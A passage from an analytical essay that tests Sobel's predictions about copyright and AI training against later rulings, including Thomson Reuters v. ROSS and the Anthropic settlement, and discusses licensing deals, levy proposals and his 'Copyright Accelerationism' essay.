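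ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters took thousands of questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the passages they labelled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS used the memos to train its program to recognize which passages answer which questions.

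On 11 February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware district court, revised his own 2023 opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters against ROSS. Bibas (2025) found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes, and that its use was commercial and not transformative because it shared Westlaw's purpose. On the fourth factor, market harm, he found that ROSS had meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw, and he also counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the conclusion about ROSS's purpose puzzling, since Bibas acknowledged that ROSS's program did not show users the headnotes.

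On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, which appears to be the latest ruling on fair use and AI training and the first by an appeals court. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that the use was not fair because ROSS aspired to compete directly with Westlaw by using Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose. ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

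It is less clear how much the case helps Sobel's claim about licence fees. Thomson Reuters had argued on appeal that ROSS harmed an emerging market for training data as well as Westlaw subscriptions, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the appeal ruling as denying fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. This reading goes well beyond the court's summary of its holding, which rests on purpose and competition and does not mention licences. Thomson Reuters had also refused to license the material to ROSS, so it had not wanted the fee it lost from this customer.

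A legal search tool is an imperfect test of Sobel's argument because, as Montgomery-Reeves pointed out, ROSS's program created no new expression. Under Sobel's 2017 distinction, it looks more like Google's book search than Jukedeck's automated composer, so it should have had the stronger claim to fair use. But ROSS lost, while Anthropic and Meta, whose models do write, won on training. Sobel's 2019 term, market-encroaching use, fits the ruling against ROSS better because it covers threats to the market. Even so, Westlaw was losing subscribers to a rival research service, whereas Sobel's composers would lose work to a program trained on their songs.

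Critics disagree about what the ruling means for other AI companies. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, accused the judges of getting merger wrong and doing a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language. If little of that wording deserved protection, ROSS took mostly ideas and law, which even Sobel thought a company may use.

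Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) draws the opposite lesson. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* presents the decision as a warning to the companies Sobel had in mind. Copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test almost immediately how far the decision extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling should help plaintiffs most where a developer copies a company's material to build a rival product for the same customers. A novelist suing Meta is in a weaker position, because few people use Llama in place of her book.

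### Outputs and the undecided cases

Sobel set infringing outputs aside in 2017, but they have become central to the litigation. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* challenged only the use of their books as inputs, and Judge Alsup relied on the fact that none of their text had appeared in the outputs. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but Judge Chhabria found that it could not produce enough text to matter. Both judges were willing to excuse the copying, on which Sobel had based his comparison with a human reader. Neither ruling forecloses an argument by an author who can show her own expression in a model's outputs.

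Authors have made that argument against OpenAI in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling *Authors Guild v. OpenAI* and *New York Times v. OpenAI* together. In October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. He compared George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's detailed summary of it and thought a reader could find the two substantially similar because the summary repeated the plot, characters and themes. He did not decide whether such a summary is fair use.

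Stein also has to rule on whether the training was fair use. Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, has asked for judgment on books as well as news articles (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The news publishers, who say the companies copied 10.8 million of their works, were still waiting for a decision on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

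The federal government has sided with the companies, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. At the end of October, OpenAI published extracts from that brief and 19 others on its side, including one by Sag and one by Lee and another law professor. Rijo notes that OpenAI chose the extracts and mentioned no brief for the publishers.

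Several of these briefs argue against the market dilution theory. The Computer and Communications Industry Association also revives the argument that developers analyse works instead of consuming them, although neither Alsup nor Chhabria excused training on that ground. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, thinks that training the models is probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, as ChatGPT does, probably is not.

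In March 2026, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic answered that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

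Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She has called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Lyrics are a harder case for a developer than novels because a song is short enough for a chatbot to reproduce in full.

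In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists are suing the makers of image generators, partly on the theory that a model can hold copies of their pictures in mathematical form. Judge William Orrick let them proceed on that theory in August 2024. It resembles Charlesworth's claim that works remain in a model, and it would strengthen a plaintiff's case considerably, because a company that distributes such a model would also be distributing the copies. In September 2026 Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), so he is unlikely to rule on fair use before then.

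## Whether both outcomes were bad, and who has been paid

Sobel's fair use dilemma rests on the assumption that courts would give a single broad answer on whether training is fair use. So far they have decided the question in parts. Two judges found that training on books was fair use, and an appeals court ruled against a search engine. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a dispute about piracy.

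### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, two months after Alsup's ruling left it facing a trial over the pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement is the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

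Sobel had warned of statutory damages between $750 and $150,000 per work. For the 482,460 works the settlement covers, Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the minimum and about $72.4 billion at the maximum. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. That comes to roughly $3,109 per work before lawyers' fees and other costs.

Sobel expected damages on this scale to cripple even a powerful company. A verdict near the upper figure might have crippled Anthropic, but it might not have survived an appeal. Martínez-Olguín noted that several courts have seen a possible due process problem when a very large class seeks statutory damages. Anthropic seems able to afford the smaller sum. It is paying in instalments through September 2027, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) dates its stock market listing to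 November 2026.

The settlement payment is closer to a penalty for piracy than to a licence fee for training. It concerns copies that Anthropic downloaded from two shadow libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic told the court that neither collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially, although some press coverage, such as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), described them as books used to train Claude. The owners gave up their claims over past training on the listed books, but Alsup had already rejected those claims. They kept any claims about the models' outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

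Sobel gave this distinction little weight in 2017. He separated authorised copies from unauthorised ones when he listed the ways training might infringe, but he did not separate pirated books from books that a developer had bought and then copied without permission. Alsup used that difference to decide which copies Anthropic had to answer for. Sobel came closer to drawing it in his example of the infringing album.

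The settlement is a poor test of Sobel's fear that a ruling against training would halt AI development or drive it abroad, because neither Alsup nor Chhabria made such a ruling. It does show that a developer can lose on part of its copying, pay for it and carry on. Some authors asked that Anthropic delete its models, but Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond the settlement, which requires the company only to destroy the pirated files.

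The threat of liability has not obviously slowed AI developers. In 2017, Sobel saw little sign that copyright deterred machine learning researchers. He thought some did not know the law, while others expected fair use to protect them or hoped not to get caught. Ignorance of the law is no longer a likely explanation. By November 2025, opponents had filed more than 50 US lawsuits against AI companies, with potential statutory damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), the transcript of a technology policy conference. Developers kept working anyway, though a final judgment against training could affect them differently.

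### Who receives the money

The novelist Courtney Milan, whose figures Writer Beware reprinted, calculated that owners will get about $3,127 per work. She subtracted about $122 million for lawyers, expenses, administration and the lead plaintiffs, then divided the rest among the 440,490 works that owners had claimed. The amount per work would have been lower if Martínez-Olguín had not cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million from the $187.5 million they requested. Two firms that Martínez-Olguín left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

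According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Faisal reported that they went out that week, at $2,203.56 per work.

For most books other than educational ones, the author and publisher split this money equally by default if the publishing contract is still in force. An author with one such book will receive about $1,560. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, expects half of about $3,000 for each, or some $21 million. Writer Beware found that many authors resented the split. One author's publisher failed to register three of her books, so she will receive nothing for them, and it will still take half of the money for the two it did register.

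Sobel claimed that large technology companies have become the users of copyrighted work and ordinary people its owners. He was right about the users, but the people he counted as the new owners, those who post on the platforms, get nothing from this settlement. It covers only books that have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the Copyright Office in time. Statutory damages also depend on registration, and few people register their holiday photographs, so these damages are mostly available to professional authors and to publishers with staff who handle the paperwork.

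Large copyright owners are prominent in other cases too. Thomson Reuters beat ROSS, a much smaller company, and music publishers are suing Anthropic. The blogger Spencer Greenhalgh is angry that Meta trained its models on his work, but he does not want to strengthen the copyright claims of publishers such as Elsevier and Cengage. He would rather criticise AI companies for their use of people's labour. Sobel wrote in 2017 that "Big Users are hegemonic, not Big Content". It would be more accurate to say that Big Content now has a richer opponent, and that individual creators depend on Big Content to bring many of the cases and then share the proceeds with it.

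The payments also do not measure what authors have lost to AI. Every work on the list earns the same amount, whether or not its sales have fallen, and that amount reflects the statutory minimum and the risks of a trial. To test Sobel's forecast about authors' livelihoods, a researcher would need to compare the earnings of creators whose work AI can replace with those of similar creators whose work it cannot.

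### Licences and the need for data

Owners might also get paid through private licences, which the Copyright Office preferred to let develop without legislation. The most publicised deal, which came to nothing, was a three-year agreement that Disney (2025) announced in December 2025. It would have let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Roytburg (2025) treated the agreement as a peace treaty in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*.

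OpenAI was to compensate Disney entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy OpenAI shares, rather than cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora. The two companies had never finalised the deal and no money had changed hands, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*.

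Disney's deal with OpenAI would not have licensed training even if it had gone ahead. It prohibited OpenAI from training on Disney's content, according to the radio station 92.9 The Wave, and it excluded performers' likenesses and voices. Disney was licensing the appearance of its characters in Sora's outputs. The deal therefore offers little support for Sobel's second claim, which depends on a market for training data.

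Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reports that Disney has since taken another route and will work with Adobe on models tailored to its own properties. Disney has a century of films to bring to such a project, but a novelist with six books has too little material and has to hope that somebody will pay for them as part of a larger collection.

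Deals between individual companies are also hard to scale. Sag points out that developers built today's generative models from massive quantities of text and images on the internet. No company can negotiate with everyone who has posted something online, which is the main reason to doubt that licensing could supply what developers need. Sobel largely agreed, and told the Patent and Trademark Office in 2019 that copyright's rules made most individual licences for training data "untenably costly".

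Michael Carrier and Derek Slater also object that a licensing requirement would protect OpenAI, Meta and Google from competition, because only the richest companies could afford to get permission. Copyhype (2025), a blog that defends copyright, replies that they have this backwards and have misdiagnosed why so few companies dominate AI. In his 2017 article, Sobel feared that strict copyright would entrench companies that could pay for good data. But he also thought that secrecy, more than copyright, kept the best datasets out of reach, because platforms gain an advantage by keeping their users' data to themselves. If he was right, a broad fair use rule would help a new company less than Carrier and Slater suppose, because the company could copy novels but not the private messages held by its largest rivals.

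### Payment by levy

Sobel proposed a levy that would buy AI companies immunity from infringement suits. After generative AI arrived, the law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed a similar levy in *Consent and Compensation* (2024). AI providers would pay it for works they use without a licence, and the money would go to the works' owners, who could also object to the use of their work. Sobel's proposal gave authors no such veto, and its levy might have paid charities or a general safety net instead.

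The Anthropic settlement offers some evidence about which version is practical, though it came from a lawsuit rather than a legislature. Like a levy, it let the company pay, keep its models and gain protection from some claims. It gave every claimed work an equal share, which avoided having to value each book. Finding the owners proved easier than Sobel might have expected, since he had feared that paying so many would require very convoluted accounting. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. The administrator's estimated expenses were about $15 million, or 1% of the fund.

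This is encouraging for a levy that pays the owners of books, but less so for one that covers the open web. The settlement's administrator could start from copyright registrations, commercial book data and information from more than 170 publishers, and no comparable records exist for forum posts. For that kind of training data, Sobel's idea of paying into a common fund still looks more workable than Pasquale and Sun's. A levy would also have to continue from year to year, whereas the settlement covers one company's past conduct and gives authors nothing for future books.

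### Copyright Accelerationism

Sobel has since proposed a very different remedy. In December 2023 he posted a draft of *Copyright Accelerationism*, an essay for a 2025 symposium in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*. He argues that scholars who defend AI training as fair use are still responding to an earlier dispute, in which they resisted film studios' and record companies' attempts to expand copyright. He calls this habit decelerationism. According to Digital Watch's *AI industry's copyright 'fair use' doctrine and the call for equitable reforms*, he criticised free culture activists on the same ground in an article for *The Economist*, saying that they were unintentionally helping the AI industry.

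He objects that "a win for AI would be a win for AI" and would not extend to anyone else. He imagines a defendant who says she torrented a Beatles album only to learn to write songs like Lennon and McCartney, and he thinks a court would laugh at her. He was already making this complaint in 2017, when he asked why a scholar who analyses millions of texts by computer should pay nothing while an ordinary reader must pay for each book.

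The rulings partly support this. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads from shadow libraries by what the company later built, but a student who downloaded the same novels to study them would be unlikely to get similar treatment. Alsup was stricter and held Anthropic to roughly the rule that applies to human readers.

Sobel proposes applying copyright to AI in full, including its long terms and limited fair use protections, until the industry finds the law intolerable. He argues that AI companies have the money and influence to change the law, and that scholars should refuse them any special exemption so that they have to seek reforms that also benefit human readers. The investor Marc Andreessen had warned that copyright liability would upset a decade of expectations on which people had based their investments. Sobel replied, "Sounds like you might've made a bad bet," and asked what Andreessen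 would do to save it. SpicyIP's *Copyright Ma(r)ximalism!* (2025), a response from India, summarises the strategy as enforcing copyright against humans and machines alike until reform is the only choice left.

This reverses much of the 2017 proposal. The levy was a special arrangement for AI, which an accelerationist refuses to grant. It would have paid creators, whereas the essay is mainly about what people are free to read and learn from. In 2017 Sobel wanted to avert a categorical ruling against training, but he now wants to use the prospect of one as a threat. The two do share a tactic, since he had already written in 2017 that the legal danger to AI gave progressive policymakers leverage.

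The law professor Christopher Buccafusco reviewed the essay for Jotwell in June 2025. He admired it as a provocation to scholars who favour narrow copyright, but found too little detail on which reforms the strategy should produce and how its supporters would pressure the industry's backers. Sobel concedes that the strategy might fail.

Buccafusco's second criticism looks more serious since the Anthropic settlement. The strategy works only if AI companies would rather change the law than pay the people who can sue them. Anthropic paid, and the law stayed the same for everyone else. If other companies do the same, strict enforcement will mostly reward owners of large catalogues of registered works, and readers who want to learn from a book will still have to buy it.
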